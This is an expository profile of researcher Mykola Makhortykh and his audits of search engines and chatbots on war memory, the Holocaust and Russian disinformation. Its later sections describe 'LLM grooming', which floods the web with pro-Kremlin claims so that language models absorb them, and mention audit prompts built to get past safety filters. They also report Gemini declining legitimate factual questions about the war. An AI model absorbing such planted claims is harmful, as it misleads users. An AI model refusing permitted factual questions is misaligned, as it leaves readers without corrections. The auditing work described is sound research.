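# Mykola Makhortykh: from the study of war memory in Amsterdam to auditing algorithms in Bern

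## How did Makhortykh get from war memory in Amsterdam to algorithms in Bern?

Mykola Makhortykh is a Ukrainian-born media scholar and Alfred Landecker lecturer at the University of Bern in Switzerland. He studies how search engines, news recommenders and chatbots handle politics and history, especially the Holocaust and Russia's war against Ukraine. A chatbot answers questions in conversation using a large language model, which produces text by predicting the next word or part of a word.

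Much of his work consists of algorithm audits, which are studies that feed chosen inputs to a system whose workings outsiders cannot see and systematically analyse the outputs. The companies that run search engines and chatbots publish little about how their systems produce a particular ranking or answer. People who debate whether these systems spread disinformation therefore need someone to query them many times and count the results.

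Before he studied algorithms, Makhortykh wrote his doctorate on collective memory, meaning the versions of the past that a group shares, passes on and argues over. He looked especially at memory wars, which are public conflicts between groups or states over how to interpret the past. Eastern Europe has had many of these conflicts, most often about the Second World War.

### From Kyiv to Bern

Makhortykh took a BA in history and an MA in archaeology at Taras Shevchenko University in Kyiv, then a joint MA in Euroculture from Göttingen and the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. The University of Bern's profile page, *Dr. Mykola Makhortykh*, also lists a BA in computer science from the University of the People, an online university. He did his doctoral research in Amsterdam under Ellen Rutten and Sudha Rajagopalan. Rutten had written with Vera Zvereva on "web wars" in post-socialist countries.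 He defended his thesis, *From myths to memes*, on 27 September 2017.

He stayed in Amsterdam but moved from Slavonic studies to a postdoctoral position in data science, where he worked on FairNews, a project about fairness in the systems that pick news articles for individual readers. According to the Alfred Landecker Foundation's profile, *Mykola Makhortykh*, he worked at both the university's communication science school and its Institute for Information Law during those years.

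Only indirect evidence is available for the date of his move to Bern, and it is consistent with late 2019 or 2020. *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account* (Harambam and Makhortykh, 2019), a conference paper from September 2019, still listed his Amsterdam address. The Swiss project he joined in Bern ran from 2019 to 2023, and his Bern profile lists another project, on the algorithmic curation of political information, for 2020–2021.

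The first of those Swiss projects was about how populist radical-right attitudes develop among people who can choose from many sources of information. He then became Landecker lecturer, with a project on algorithms and Holocaust memory that the University of Bern dates to 2022–2026. In October 2026 the university still listed him under that title, with the staff grade "Post-Doc". Some of his listed projects, including an audit of web search before Swiss popular votes, run into 2027, so his work in Bern does not seem to depend on Landecker funding alone.

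### A pogrom on YouTube

Makhortykh's thesis opens with a YouTube video uploaded on 27 March 2014, days after Russia annexed Crimea, and with the comments below it. The video set black-and-white photographs to Yiddish music. They showed people, most of them civilians, humiliating, beating and killing Jews in the western Ukrainian city of L'viv in the summer of 1941.

A month later, the first commenter urged viewers to remember the guilt of Ukrainians who had collaborated with the Nazis. Dozens of comments followed. Some users mourned, some insulted Jews, and some called for the killing of "Banderites", followers of the wartime nationalist leader Stepan Bandera. By then people also used the word for anyone with pro-Ukrainian views. The comments with the most votes drew parallels between 1941 and the current conflict. In one of these, from 2015, a user claimed that "they" had wanted to do the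 same to Russians in the Donbas, and cited Odesa, where clashes and a fire on 2 May 2014 had killed dozens of people, most of them pro-Russian protesters.

In less than two years the video reached a hundred thousand views and rose to the top of search results for the L'viv pogrom, so people looking up the 1941 massacre found an argument about the events of 2014.

Makhortykh asked what happens to memories of this kind when they move online in post-socialist countries. He followed two episodes. The first began on 30 June 1941, when German troops entered L'viv. The city's prisons held the bodies of inmates, most of them Ukrainian, whom the Soviet secret police (the NKVD) had murdered days before. The discovery of the bodies set off a pogrom, which the Germans and the Organization of Ukrainian Nationalists (OUN) encouraged. That same evening, OUN members proclaimed the restoration of a Ukrainian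 state, allied with Germany. The Soviet crimes, the murder of Jews and the claim to statehood all took place within a few days, and different groups remember each of them.

His other case is the Red Army's capture of Kyiv on 6 November 1943, the eve of the anniversary of the October Revolution. Soviet histories celebrated it as a liberation. Some Ukrainian historians have since argued that the Soviet command rushed the attack to take the city before the holiday, and sent in local men who were barely trained or armed. Estimates of the dead and wounded range from 133,000 to 380,000.

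He studied both episodes on Wikipedia, YouTube and VKontakte, a Russian counterpart of Facebook and then the region's most popular social network. His observations date mainly from September 2012 to March 2016, a period that includes the Euromaidan protests, the annexation of Crimea and the start of the fighting in the Donbas. He used content analysis, mostly by hand. He read articles and comments, watched clips and sorted them by genre, and used simple counts of views, likes and edits alongside this material.

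### The same event, several pasts

Although they were subject to the same neutrality policy, the Ukrainian and Russian Wikipedia articles on the proclamation of 30 June 1941 differed, starting with their titles. The Ukrainian title used "Act of Restoration" of the Ukrainian state, which implies that such a state had existed before. The Russian title used "Act of Declaration", which came out of an edit war in 2011. The Russian article's background section covered 1939–1941, focused on collaboration with the Nazis and left out the short-lived Ukrainian republics that followed the First World War.

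Makhortykh also measured the overlap between language versions as the share of internal links that led to the same pages. For the Kyiv articles, the figure was 0.64 between Russian and Ukrainian, 0.53 between Ukrainian and English, and 0.45 between Russian and English. The Russian and Ukrainian editors linked to much the same people, places and events, but the Russian article stressed how deeply the Germans had dug in, while the Ukrainian one stressed how far the Red Army outnumbered them.

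Makhortykh found harsher examples on YouTube, where his searches turned up 40 relevant clips on the L'viv pogrom and 50 on the Battle of Kyiv. Several of the L'viv clips reused German footage from 1941 in which Jews clear the bodies of NKVD victims from a prison yard. One Ukrainian clip presented these Jews as Ukrainians recovering their dead relatives, while a Russian-language uploader presented the bodies as Jewish and Polish victims of Ukrainian nationalists. Makhortykh calls this the theft of suffering. He adds that uploaders did not disclose that some of the material came from a Nazi newsreel, and that viewers could easily mistake it for plain documentary evidence.

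The dispute over Kyiv was about how many Soviet soldiers died in the battle. One Russian-titled tribute claimed that fewer than one per cent of them did. Ukrainian documentaries put the number of dead at anywhere from 417,000 to a million, which is more than the highest of the historians' estimates above.

Some types of video drew much more attention than others. Amateur tributes to the dead, which Makhortykh calls requiems, had a median of about 2,000 views and documentaries about 1,050, compared with 241 for clips from television shows and 156 for amateur reports of commemorations. He suggests that requiems and documentaries offered a more emotional and authentic experience. But historical footage with no commentary from the uploader had a median of 1,344 views and drew the longest comment thread (522 comments), so looking authentic may have mattered more than emotional staging. He notes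 that he ran no statistical tests on these figures.

On VKontakte he compared two opposed communities, one that glorified the OUN and its allied insurgent army and one dedicated to denouncing them. Long posts that tied the war to current politics attracted the most comments, while old photographs with a line or two of text attracted likes. The posts and comments were fragmentary and often abusive. In December 2015 the anti-nationalist group marked the birthday of General Nikolai Vatutin and praised his part in the liberation of Kyiv. A user from Zaporizhzhia replied that "occupation" would be the more precise word. The discussion ended a day later, when another user called him an idiot and added an ethnic slur.

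Makhortykh found that war memory took a different form on each platform, depending on its architecture and its users' habits: quasi-academic articles on Wikipedia, audiovisual clips on YouTube, and scattered reactions on VKontakte. On all three, the images and phrases came mostly from mainstream media and national history-writing, and family stories hardly appeared. Interest rose around anniversaries. People also used the past to argue about the present, increasingly after 2013. After the Euromaidan protests, users went from arguing about history with politics in mind to arguing about politics in the vocabulary of the war.

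### The hopeful theories

These findings challenged more optimistic theories of memory. In 2002 Daniel Levy and Natan Sznaider had used the Holocaust as their example to describe the rise of "cosmopolitan" memory, which crosses national and ethnic boundaries and recognises the history of others. Digital media seemed well suited to spreading it. Elena Trubina, who studied Russian-language blogs about Victory Day, concluded that online discussion was weakening the one-sided Soviet story. Britta Knudsen and Carsten Stage thought YouTube made commemoration more democratic because ordinary people could publicly disagree with the official version.

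Makhortykh accepts part of this. Soviet, Russian and Ukrainian versions of the same battle appeared side by side on one site, which public ceremonies in either country seldom allowed. He also found clips that broke the pattern, such as two films by a Jewish studio in western Ukraine. They set the pogrom within a longer history of Jewish life in L'viv, before and after the war, while most tributes moved from scenes of humiliation to corpses. In *Remediating the past* (2017), a journal article on the Kyiv clips, Makhortykh still accepts that YouTube could democratise the memory of the war.

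Makhortykh disputes that contact between users from different countries led to agreement. They mostly repeated their national versions of the past to each other. He argues that online memory was national in content even though its format was transnational.

The evidence is convincing as an account of what Makhortykh saw, because the same failure turns up in encyclopedia titles, film captions and comment threads. It is weaker as a test of the general theory. He chose two VKontakte groups that existed to oppose each other, so hostility there was close to guaranteed. He collected the YouTube clips in March 2015, during a war between the countries whose citizens were arguing. The thesis shows that shared platforms do not produce a shared memory under those conditions, which is enough to reject the hope that they do so automatically. We can't tell from it what the same platforms would do in peacetime.

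The hope remained in his work. The Alfred Landecker Foundation's description of his later project again lists a cosmopolitan memory of atrocities among the things algorithmic systems could help bring about.

### FairNews and the turn to auditing

Through the FairNews project, Makhortykh moved from studying the content on a platform to studying the systems that select it. The Dutch research council NWO funded the project, and De Persgroep, a large newspaper publisher, was its partner. Political and communication scholars in Amsterdam worked on it with computer scientists at Delft.

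One result was SIREN, a tool that simulates how a news recommender affects what its readers read over time. *Understanding the effect of recommender systems in online news environments* (2018), a blog post by a member of the team, describes how it works. A publisher chooses a recommendation algorithm and enters assumptions about its articles and readers, and SIREN simulates those readers using the site. It then calculates two measures of diversity. Long-tail novelty is how far recommendations reach beyond the most popular articles, and unexpectedness is how far they depart from what a reader has already read. In a case study on US news media, a simple method that recommends items close to a reader's earlier choices had about the same potential to increase diversity as a much more sophisticated one. According to the post, a simulation shows tendencies and is not guaranteed to match reality.

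The other strand was about what readers wanted. In February 2019, Harambam, Makhortykh and two colleagues ran four focus groups with 21 Dutch news readers aged 20 to 65. They demonstrated a mock news site on a big screen, with dummy text in place of articles. The site let readers adjust the profile that went into the system, choose the algorithm that processed it, or re-sort the resulting list. The algorithms included characters such as the "Diplomat", which was meant to provide news from the other ideological side.

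The participants liked seeing their own reading history and choosing the algorithm, but most did not consider re-sorting the finished list real control. They also kept asking questions that the interface could not answer, such as how the Diplomat knew their political leaning and what data made another reader "similar". One participant in the second group expected such controls to give only "an illusion of transparency and control". The study had 21 participants, some of whom came because the topic already interested them, so it can show which worries exist but not how common they are. The participants also never used the controls in daily life.

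Makhortykh has continued this line of work. *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design* (Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh, 2025) discusses how to build journalistic values into the algorithms that newsrooms use.

Makhortykh's thesis partly explains his turn to auditing. In its closing pages he names the small, hand-processed samples as a limitation and warns that his choice of search queries may have influenced the results. He proposes automatic data collection, which would allow many more queries. He had already tried something similar. Digital Icons' author page, *Mykola Makhortykh*, lists an essay on Stepan Bandera that demonstrates web-scraping, the automatic collection of data from websites, as a tool for memory studies.

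The rest is inference from the studies, since he does not tell the story this way in any of them. To find clips about the L'viv pogrom, he ran two YouTube searches on a single day in March 2015. They returned 343 videos, 40 of which he could use. In the thesis, he treats this as a nuisance of data collection. The search engine he was using as a tool was already part of his subject, because its ranking decided whether any Ukrainian teenager with the same question saw a Nazi newsreel or a survivor's return to the city.

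The thesis also attributes the differences between Wikipedia, YouTube and VKontakte partly to each platform's design and partly to its users' customs, but comparing finished posts and comments cannot separate the two influences. To do that, a researcher has to hold the user constant and vary the system, or the reverse. SIREN did this with simulated readers and algorithms that the team could configure. Outsiders cannot configure Google's or Yandex's algorithms, so their remaining option is to send controlled queries to the live search engines and record the results.

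The methods listed in *Mykola Makhortykh*, his speaker profile for the 2024 edition of the digital culture conference re:publica, roughly follow the course of his career. He had used content analysis in his thesis and focus groups in FairNews. The profile also lists a newer method, agent-based testing, in which many scripted browsers imitate identical users and send the same query to a search engine at the same moment.

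## What did the search engine audits with Aleksandra Urman and Roberto Ulloa find?

Makhortykh developed his search engine audits with Aleksandra Urman and Roberto Ulloa. Between February 2020 and May 2021, they collected data in 15 rounds from up to eight search engines. They used the results to write about the pandemic, US elections, conspiracy theories and mass atrocities.

Urman came from political science. According to the University of Zurich, she studied in Moscow and Budapest and defended her doctorate at Bern in May 2020. Her thesis was on political polarisation on social media in different countries, and she also researched far-right communities on Telegram. She joined Zurich's Social Computing Group as a postdoctoral researcher in September 2020, and the university still lists her there.

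Ulloa's background is in computing and simulation. During the audits Ulloa worked at GESIS, a German social science institute. Its list of Ulloa's publications includes a thesis on artificial societies modelled on the Maya, a textbook on programming in Python, and a master's thesis from Costa Rica on using randomness to stop an opponent from working out a program's strategy. The team later faced a similar problem with search engines. By April 2024 the University of Konstanz's page *Roberto Ulloa* listed Ulloa as part of its research cluster on the politics of inequality. Ulloa also took part in later work on atrocity denial in language models.

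How the three divided the work is partly guesswork. Ulloa is first author of the paper on the software, Urman of the one on conspiracy theories, and Makhortykh of those on history. These topics fit their training.

### How the virtual agents worked

Outsiders can collect search results through an API, the channel a company provides for other programs, but these results sometimes differ from what the web page shows. They can also ask volunteers to install tracking software, which captures real searches, but the volunteers search at different times, in different places and with different browsing histories. Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2021), in *Scaling up Search Engine Audits*, instead recommend agent-based testing, which uses scripted browsers they call virtual agents.

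For *How search engines disseminate information about COVID-19*, Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2020) audited six search engines on 26 February 2020, two weeks before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. They rented 100 virtual machines in Amazon's cloud and installed Chrome and Firefox on each, which gave them 200 agents. They assigned 32 or 33 agents to each search engine: Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo, the Russian engine Yandex and the Chinese engine Baidu.

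Each browser had two extensions. One typed the query, clicked and scrolled until it had loaded about 50 results, which took less than three minutes. The other saved every page and sent it to a central server. The agents searched for "coronavirus" in English, Russian and Chinese. They all started each query at the same time, with seven minutes between queries. Before each new round, the software deleted cookies, history, cache and other stored data so that one search would not influence the next.

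With this set-up, browsing history, location and time of day cannot explain why two agents on the same engine get different results. The main remaining explanation is randomisation, meaning that the engine varies its results even between identical users.

The method worked less well on Yandex, which shows a captcha after too many searches from one internet address. In a round from late February 2020, about 65% of the Chrome agents and 49% of the Firefox agents assigned to Yandex collected at least one page of text results. By October the figures had fallen to 5% and 1%. From March 2021 the team reduced the problem by collecting only Yandex's first page of text and news results. Findings about Yandex often rest on fewer agents than those about its competitors.

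### Measuring how far two lists agree

To compare the results, the team calculated two measures for each of the 19,900 possible pairs of agents. The Jaccard index is the number of results that two lists share, divided by the number of different results in both lists together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two lists of ten results share five, they contain 15 different results between them, so the index is 5/15, or 0.33. The index runs from 0 to 1 and can look surprisingly low. For two lists of 50, a value of 0.25 means they share 20 results.

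The Jaccard index ignores order, which matters because people rarely look beyond the first few results. The team therefore also used rank-biased overlap. This measure takes the top result of each list, then the top two, then the top three and so on, and works out at each depth *d* what share of the results the lists have in common, *A<sub>d</sub>*. It then averages these shares, with less weight on each further depth:

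$$RBO = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

The researcher chooses the parameter *p*, between 0 and 1. A lower value puts more weight on the top of the list. If two long lists are identical except that the first two results are swapped, their Jaccard index is 1, but their rank-biased overlap is 0.8 when *p* is 0.8 and 0.95 when *p* is 0.95. The team used both values, 0.8 to look at the top few results and 0.95 to cover roughly the first 30.

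### Is reliable information a matter of luck?

Most pairs of search engines had less than 25% similarity on every measure. Google and DuckDuckGo shared almost no results. DuckDuckGo and Yahoo were the exception, at almost 50%, probably because both draw partly on Bing's results.

Agents on the same engine also received different results. On Yahoo and Baidu, identical agents got largely the same pages in a different order. On Google and Bing, the top ten results were consistent and the differences came further down. DuckDuckGo's rankings varied a lot in Chrome. Results for "coronavirus" were less stable than those for established topics such as "US elections", perhaps because the subject was new and the engines had little data on what users wanted.

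The types of source differed too. Health organisations made up almost half of the 20 most frequent English results on Bing, but less than a quarter of those on Google, Yahoo and Yandex. Google favoured government pages, including those of city councils. Yandex's top results included alternative media such as a site called coronavirusleaks.com.

Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa argue that when search engines randomise results, users do not choose what they see and cannot know what others see, so access to reliable information becomes "simply a matter of luck". They concede that randomisation can help people discover things by varying what they see, but object to it during emergencies, when a society needs consistent and accurate information. They suspect that companies shuffle results to test which order keeps users most engaged, but say the real reasons are unknown. They ask whether search engines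 should suspend randomisation in public emergencies, and suggest letting users opt out of it, an idea close to the reader controls that Makhortykh had tested in FairNews.

The data support this argument better for DuckDuckGo and Yandex, where the top ten results also varied, than for Google, where the randomisation mostly affected results below the top ten, which few people reach. Both measures also count links and ignore what the pages contain, so two agents could receive entirely different lists of sound medical advice and score zero. The coding of sources is better evidence about quality, but it covers only the 20 most common English results per engine, so it doesn't show how often individual users got a bad list.

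### Conspiracy theories, clean browsers and real users

In a later study, *Where the Earth is flat and 9/11 is an inside job*, Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues (2021) used agents to query five search engines from Ohio, California and London in March and May 2021. Three of their queries named conspiracy theories ("flat earth", "new world order", "qanon") and three named subjects that attract them ("9/11", "illuminati", "george soros"). Two coders assessed all 375 links from the first page of results by reading the pages themselves.

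Google returned almost no results that promoted conspiracy theories, and Yandex returned the most. On Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, between a quarter and half of the results for "flat earth" and "illuminati" promoted a conspiracy theory. The location and month of the search made little difference. Urman and colleagues attribute Google's results to its deliberate efforts against misinformation and conclude that its competitors could do the same. This is a good use of an audit because all five engines drew on the same web, so Google's results show that the others could have ranked these pages lower.

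They also argue that because people trust search results, someone merely curious about 9/11 could come across a conspiracy theory and start to believe it. They cite other research for this but did not test it, and they could not have tested it with virtual agents, which have no beliefs to change. The agents also have no browsing history, and earlier research that Ulloa and colleagues review found that history and location both change Google's results. The agents type the searches the researchers give them, and someone who searches for "is the earth flat" may get a different list from someone who searches for "flat earth".

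An audit can therefore show what an engine returned to a blank user for a given query at a given time and place. Researchers need tracking data from real users to learn how many people saw those pages, and surveys or experiments to learn how the pages affected them. Ulloa has since studied part of this question with Celina Kacperski. The GESIS list includes their 2023 article, whose title says that ranking and representativeness "outweigh familiarity in news selection".

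### The Holocaust in image search

Virtual agents let Makhortykh return to a problem from his thesis, when YouTube's ranking determined which clips of the L'viv pogrom he found. In late February 2020, the 200 agents also searched for images of the Holocaust. The team took the 50 most frequent images from each of the six engines and matched them against the collections of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, as Makhortykh explains in *Algorithmic Auditing, the Holocaust, and Search Engine Bias*, a guest post for an academic blog.

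Between 6% and 35% of the images had nothing to do with the Holocaust. Baidu did worst, with death metal and exploitation films among its results. Other errors were harder to spot. Several engines prominently displayed a photograph of children behind barbed wire that actually shows Russian children in a Finnish-run camp in Petrozavodsk.

Auschwitz accounted for more than half of the camp images on every engine except Bing. Majdanek appeared only on Yandex. No engine returned an image of Sobibor or Chelmno, where the Germans murdered well over a hundred thousand people. Only one or two images across all six engines showed the mass shootings in Eastern Europe. Makhortykh considers this a form of bias, because the places people see influence which victims they remember. He cannot tell whether the algorithms or the available material caused it. The available material must explain some of it,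 because the Germans demolished Treblinka, Sobibor and Belzec in 1943, so nobody could photograph their liberation.

The full study, *Hey, Google, is it what the Holocaust looked like?* (2021), compared English and Russian queries. Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa report that commemoration and the liberation of the camps were common themes across engines and languages, but much else varied. They also found images that promoted antisemitism and Holocaust denial.

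*Does it get better with time?* (Makhortykh, Urman and colleagues, 2024) compared the February 2020 images from Google, Bing and Yandex with a new set from March 2021. Relevance had improved, from 91% to 100% on Bing. But the share of historical photographs among the relevant images had fallen from 85% to 60% on Google and from 98% to 85% on Bing, as pictures of present-day memorials replaced them. Auschwitz had become even more dominant, accounting for 76% of the camp images on Google, 72% on Yandex and 55% on Bing.

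Makhortykh and colleagues admit that nobody has settled what a good result would be. If three-quarters of the results are about Auschwitz, that is a failure if a search engine should teach people about the range of the Holocaust, but a success if it should show them what they expect to see. Measuring that share in an audit doesn't determine which aim a search engine should have.

### The Holodomor and the "memory warriors"

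The Holodomor was the famine that Stalin's policies caused in Soviet Ukraine in 1932–1933, killing millions. Ukraine and several Western countries recognise it as a genocide, but Russia disputes this. In *Memory, counter-memory and denialism*, Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2022) examined how Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex handled this dispute.

Agents with German internet addresses searched for "holodomor" in Latin script and then in Cyrillic, where the word has the same spelling in Ukrainian and Russian. The team used 64 agents on 27 February 2020 and 20 on 8 May 2021, both before Russia's full-scale invasion. For each engine, they pooled the top ten results from all agents, which produced 208 results across the two rounds. They coded these for the type of source, the interpretation of the famine, the number of victims and any comparison with other atrocities.

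Results denying that the famine was a crime were most visible on Yandex in response to the Cyrillic query, where they made up 5 of 15 results in 2020 and 4 of 13 in 2021. Cyrillic queries also returned more comparisons with other Soviet famines, a common argument in Russian history-writing against calling the Holodomor a genocide. Distortion came from other sides as well as the Russian one. Some results, on Bing among others, put the death toll above ten million, which scholars criticise as inflated. One demographic study in Ukraine estimated 3.9 to 4.5 million deaths. A few pages on Yandex and Bing accepted that the famine was a genocide and blamed Jews for it.

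Makhortykh and colleagues conclude that search engines are "memory warriors" that take sides in the conflict. Their data don't fully support this. Yandex favoured different sides depending on the alphabet, since its most common interpretation for the Latin query was that the Holodomor was a genocide. The researchers acknowledge that more denialist material probably exists in Cyrillic. But the other engines received the same Cyrillic query and showed less denial, so Yandex's ranking or its choice of sources must have contributed, though the study doesn't show which. It used one search term in one city, with only five agents per engine in the second round.

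### Who appears as a Holocaust victim?

Makhortykh returned to Holocaust images in *Invisible in Search?* (November 2025), an audit of how Google shows the victims, written with Tobias Rohrbach of the University of Fribourg and Maryna Sydorova, who works at both Bern and Fribourg. They searched for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims" in local languages, by hand rather than with virtual agents. A service gave their browser an internet address in each of 35 locations, and they collected 4,381 images. They used image-recognition software to estimate the gender, age and facial expression of the people shown, and a language model that can process images to judge whether the scene belonged to the atrocity itself, such as a deportation or a camp.

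Museums and memorials in the West often emphasise women and children, and increasingly show victims' lives before and after the persecution. The team expected Google's image results to do the same, but they mostly did not. Women made up about 40% of the people shown and minors 14.4%, and 75.7% of the results showed an atrocity context. Neither the number of memorial sites in a country nor its level of gender equality predicted what its users would see. In countries that had lost more people to the Holocaust, a smaller share of the images showed people, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Women looked happy or smiled slightly more often than men, which partly supported one of the team's expectations.

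Makhortykh and colleagues describe the typical victim on Google as an older man in an atrocity setting, and worry that this hides what women suffered and makes empathy harder. "Older" is an overstatement, since the average estimated age was 28.4. The software detected around 36,000 faces, about eight per image, so one photograph of a crowded barrack counts many times. The team also did not check whether the people were victims. Some may have been perpetrators, or politicians at a commemoration, who would tend to raise the share of adult men.

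Results varied widely between places. Almost all results for the Italian queries from Italy showed an atrocity context, compared with fewer than half for the Hebrew and Serbian queries. The team did not have many identical agents searching at once, so it could not measure how much of this variation was random, although randomisation alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

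## What did the audits of Russian disinformation find?

Makhortykh also used audits to study how the Kremlin's claims about its war against Ukraine reach people, first through search engines and from 2023 through chatbots. His main partner outside Bern is Elizaveta Kuznetsova, who in 2024 belonged to the research group on platform algorithms and digital propaganda at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin and was still at the institute in September 2026. He wrote the questions for the chatbots with Maryna Sydorova and Victoria Vziatysheva, both then at Bern. Sydorova later worked on the audit of Holocaust victims in Google's images.

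### From search results to chatbots

In *Algorithmically curated lies* (2024), Kuznetsova, Makhortykh, Sydorova, Urman and two others examined how search engines handled the Russian story that the United States was developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The story is hard to classify because the United States does support biological laboratories in Ukraine, although they do not develop weapons.

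In a broader audit on 29 and 30 January 2024, virtual agents in six countries sent 360 queries in nine languages to Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo. Coders read 2,183 of the resulting pages and judged whether each supported a particular Kremlin narrative. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), who include Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and Sydorova, report in *SWARM* that 18% did, and that the share ranged from 8% in Hindi to 36% in Russian. Half of the queries used the propaganda's wording, such as "Western sanctions are ruining Europe's economy", so these figures don't show what someone with a neutral question would see. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the supporting pages, because mainstream sites also carried such material.

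Chatbots raise a different problem because they write an answer instead of listing pages. For *In generative AI we trust*, Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT and Bing Chat as fact-checkers. They released a first version in 2023, so the results describe chatbots of that year. They wrote 25 statements on Covid-19, Ukraine, the Holocaust, climate change and LGBTQ+ debates. Some were true, some false and some "borderline", meaning partly true but misleading. Each statement appeared in English, Russian and Ukrainian, either without a source or attributed to one of four sources, such as Russian officials or American social media users, for a total of 375 prompts.

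ChatGPT's verdicts matched the answers the researchers had set in advance in 72% of cases, and Bing Chat's matched in 67%, even though Bing Chat ran on GPT-4 and ChatGPT on the older GPT-3.5. A newer model therefore did not guarantee better verdicts once each company had added its own settings and safeguards.

### Asking the same question four times

A language model chooses among the likely next words partly at random. This stochasticity makes a chatbot less repetitive, but two people who ask the same question can get different answers. Makhortykh had objected to randomised search rankings for a similar reason. *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this variation matters when the question concerns Russian disinformation.

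The team wrote 28 questions in English, which the appendix to *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) lists with their baselines. Most are yes-or-no questions, such as whether Nazis control Ukraine or whether Ukraine made up the Bucha massacre. A few are open, such as who was responsible for the crash of flight MH17. In October 2023, four people on the University of Bern's network typed every question into Perplexity, Google Bard (now Gemini) and Bing Chat (now Copilot), starting a new chat each time. With four instances of each chatbot, this produced 336 answers.

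Two coders recorded whether each answer matched the baseline fully, partly or not at all, whether it mentioned the Russian view, and whether it rebutted that view.

| Chatbot, October 2023 | Fully matched the baseline | Mentioned the Russian view | Of those, did not rebut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | 73% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Perplexity | 64% | 36% | 40% |
| Bing Chat | 56% | 24% | 35% |

The last column covers only the answers that mentioned the Russian view. Counting all answers, about 4% of Bard's, 8% of Bing Chat's and 14% of Perplexity's included Russian claims without rebutting them.

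All three chatbots consistently rejected the crudest claims, including those about Nazis and Bucha. They did worse on whether the fighting in eastern Ukraine had been a civil war and on how many Russian soldiers had died. Kremlin outlets supplied less than 1% of Perplexity's references, so they were not the main source of its errors. Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that a model may repeat a false claim from a Reuters article but leave out the article's debunking of it.

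To compare two instances of a chatbot, the team used Hamming loss, the share of prompts on which their coded answers differ:

$$H = \frac{\text{number of prompts coded differently}}{\text{number of prompts}}$$

The accuracy of two instances of Bing Chat differed on about 15 of the 28 prompts (a value of 0.53), the largest difference within one chatbot. The smallest was one prompt (0.03), between two instances of Perplexity. One instance of Bard denied that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas, while another called it a realistic possibility.

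The researchers describe the Hamming loss of 0.53 as "fundamentally different interpretations" on more than half of the prompts. That is too strong, because Hamming loss counts a change from a full match to a partial match as a difference, just like a change from true to false. They also write that more than a quarter of the answers "essentially propagate false information", but some of those answers missed the baseline for other reasons. For Russian deaths up to August 2023, the baseline was 120,000 to 240,000, and chatbots gave figures from 34,000 to 300,000. An answer of 300,000 is outside the range, but overstating Russian deaths is unlikely to serve the Kremlin. An answer that dated the war to 2022 without mentioning 2014 also counted as false.

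The finding that answers vary is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on every baseline being right. The cause of the variation is less certain. The researchers controlled for location and chat history but could not rule out some personalisation by the companies.

### Russian, Ukrainian and refusals

*Stochastic lies* used only English prompts. In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh had compared ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat across languages and found that some chatbots withheld answers to prompts in Russian on subjects sensitive for the Kremlin. For *LLMs as information warriors?*, Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues (2024) asked the same 28 questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and compared answers from October 2023 with those from May 2024. The table gives the share of answers that fully matched the baseline.

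| Chatbot | English, 2023 → 2024 | Ukrainian, 2023 → 2024 | Russian, 2023 → 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, then Gemini | 64% → 75% | 96% → 61% | 56% → 25% |
| Bing Chat/Copilot | 46% → 64% | 64% → 54% | 46% → 57% |
| Perplexity | 61% → 96% | 64% → 89% | 4% → 82% |

Perplexity's 4% reflects the trouble it had writing Russian at all in 2023. Google's chatbot did worse in both Russian and Ukrainian after Gemini replaced Bard, partly because Gemini declined more questions. Gemini gave no relevant answer to 29% of the Russian prompts and 21% of the Ukrainian ones, including one asking whether Putin was responsible for war crimes. In Russian it also often replied that a definitive answer was impossible, for instance when asked whether the Azov regiment consisted only of Nazis, a claim Bard had rejected.

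A refusal to answer avoids repeating propaganda, but it withholds the correction from a reader who may have few other places to find it. Refusing and repeating propaganda both count against accuracy here, though they harm the reader in different ways.

This comparison used only one answer per question, chatbot, language and date, so it did not account for the variation between answers that *Stochastic lies* had just measured. Bing Chat's English score for October 2023 is 46% here, but 56% when averaged over four instances. Most of its 18-point improvement could therefore be due to chance. The largest changes, such as the fall in Gemini's Russian score, are harder to attribute to chance.

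A later audit of other models suggests that asking questions in Russian does not always bring out Russian propaganda. For *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 and three models adapted from it, all free to download. They asked each model to divide 100% between a well-documented position and its Russian rival on ten disputes. With a detailed prompt in Russian, a model adapted for Ukrainian gave the documented position 50.5% on average, while one adapted for Russian gave it 78%. Kamińska and Klynina suggest that the Russian-oriented model had learned from texts that refute these narratives, which Russian-language writers have argued over for decades.

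### The dispute with NewsGuard

By early 2025 the debate had moved from whether chatbots repeat Russian claims to whether Russia was making them do so. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. According to Ridl, an online publication about Russia, the French agency Viginum exposed 193 of its sites in February 2024 and a Crimean company runs them. A year later the American Sunlight Project estimated that the network published about three million articles a year. The sites have almost no genuine readers, so some researchers suspected that they were meant to influence language models. They call this tactic LLM grooming, flooding the web with false claims so that models absorb them in training or retrieve them through search.

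In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading AI tools. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) found that the tools repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

Makhortykh, Alexandr Voronovici, Sydorova and Maxim Alyukov, who studies authoritarian communication, responded in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025). They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or coding scheme, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing answers that repeated a falsehood with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They attribute the repeated falsehoods to data voids, which are topics with few reliable sources. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic uses whatever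 it finds.

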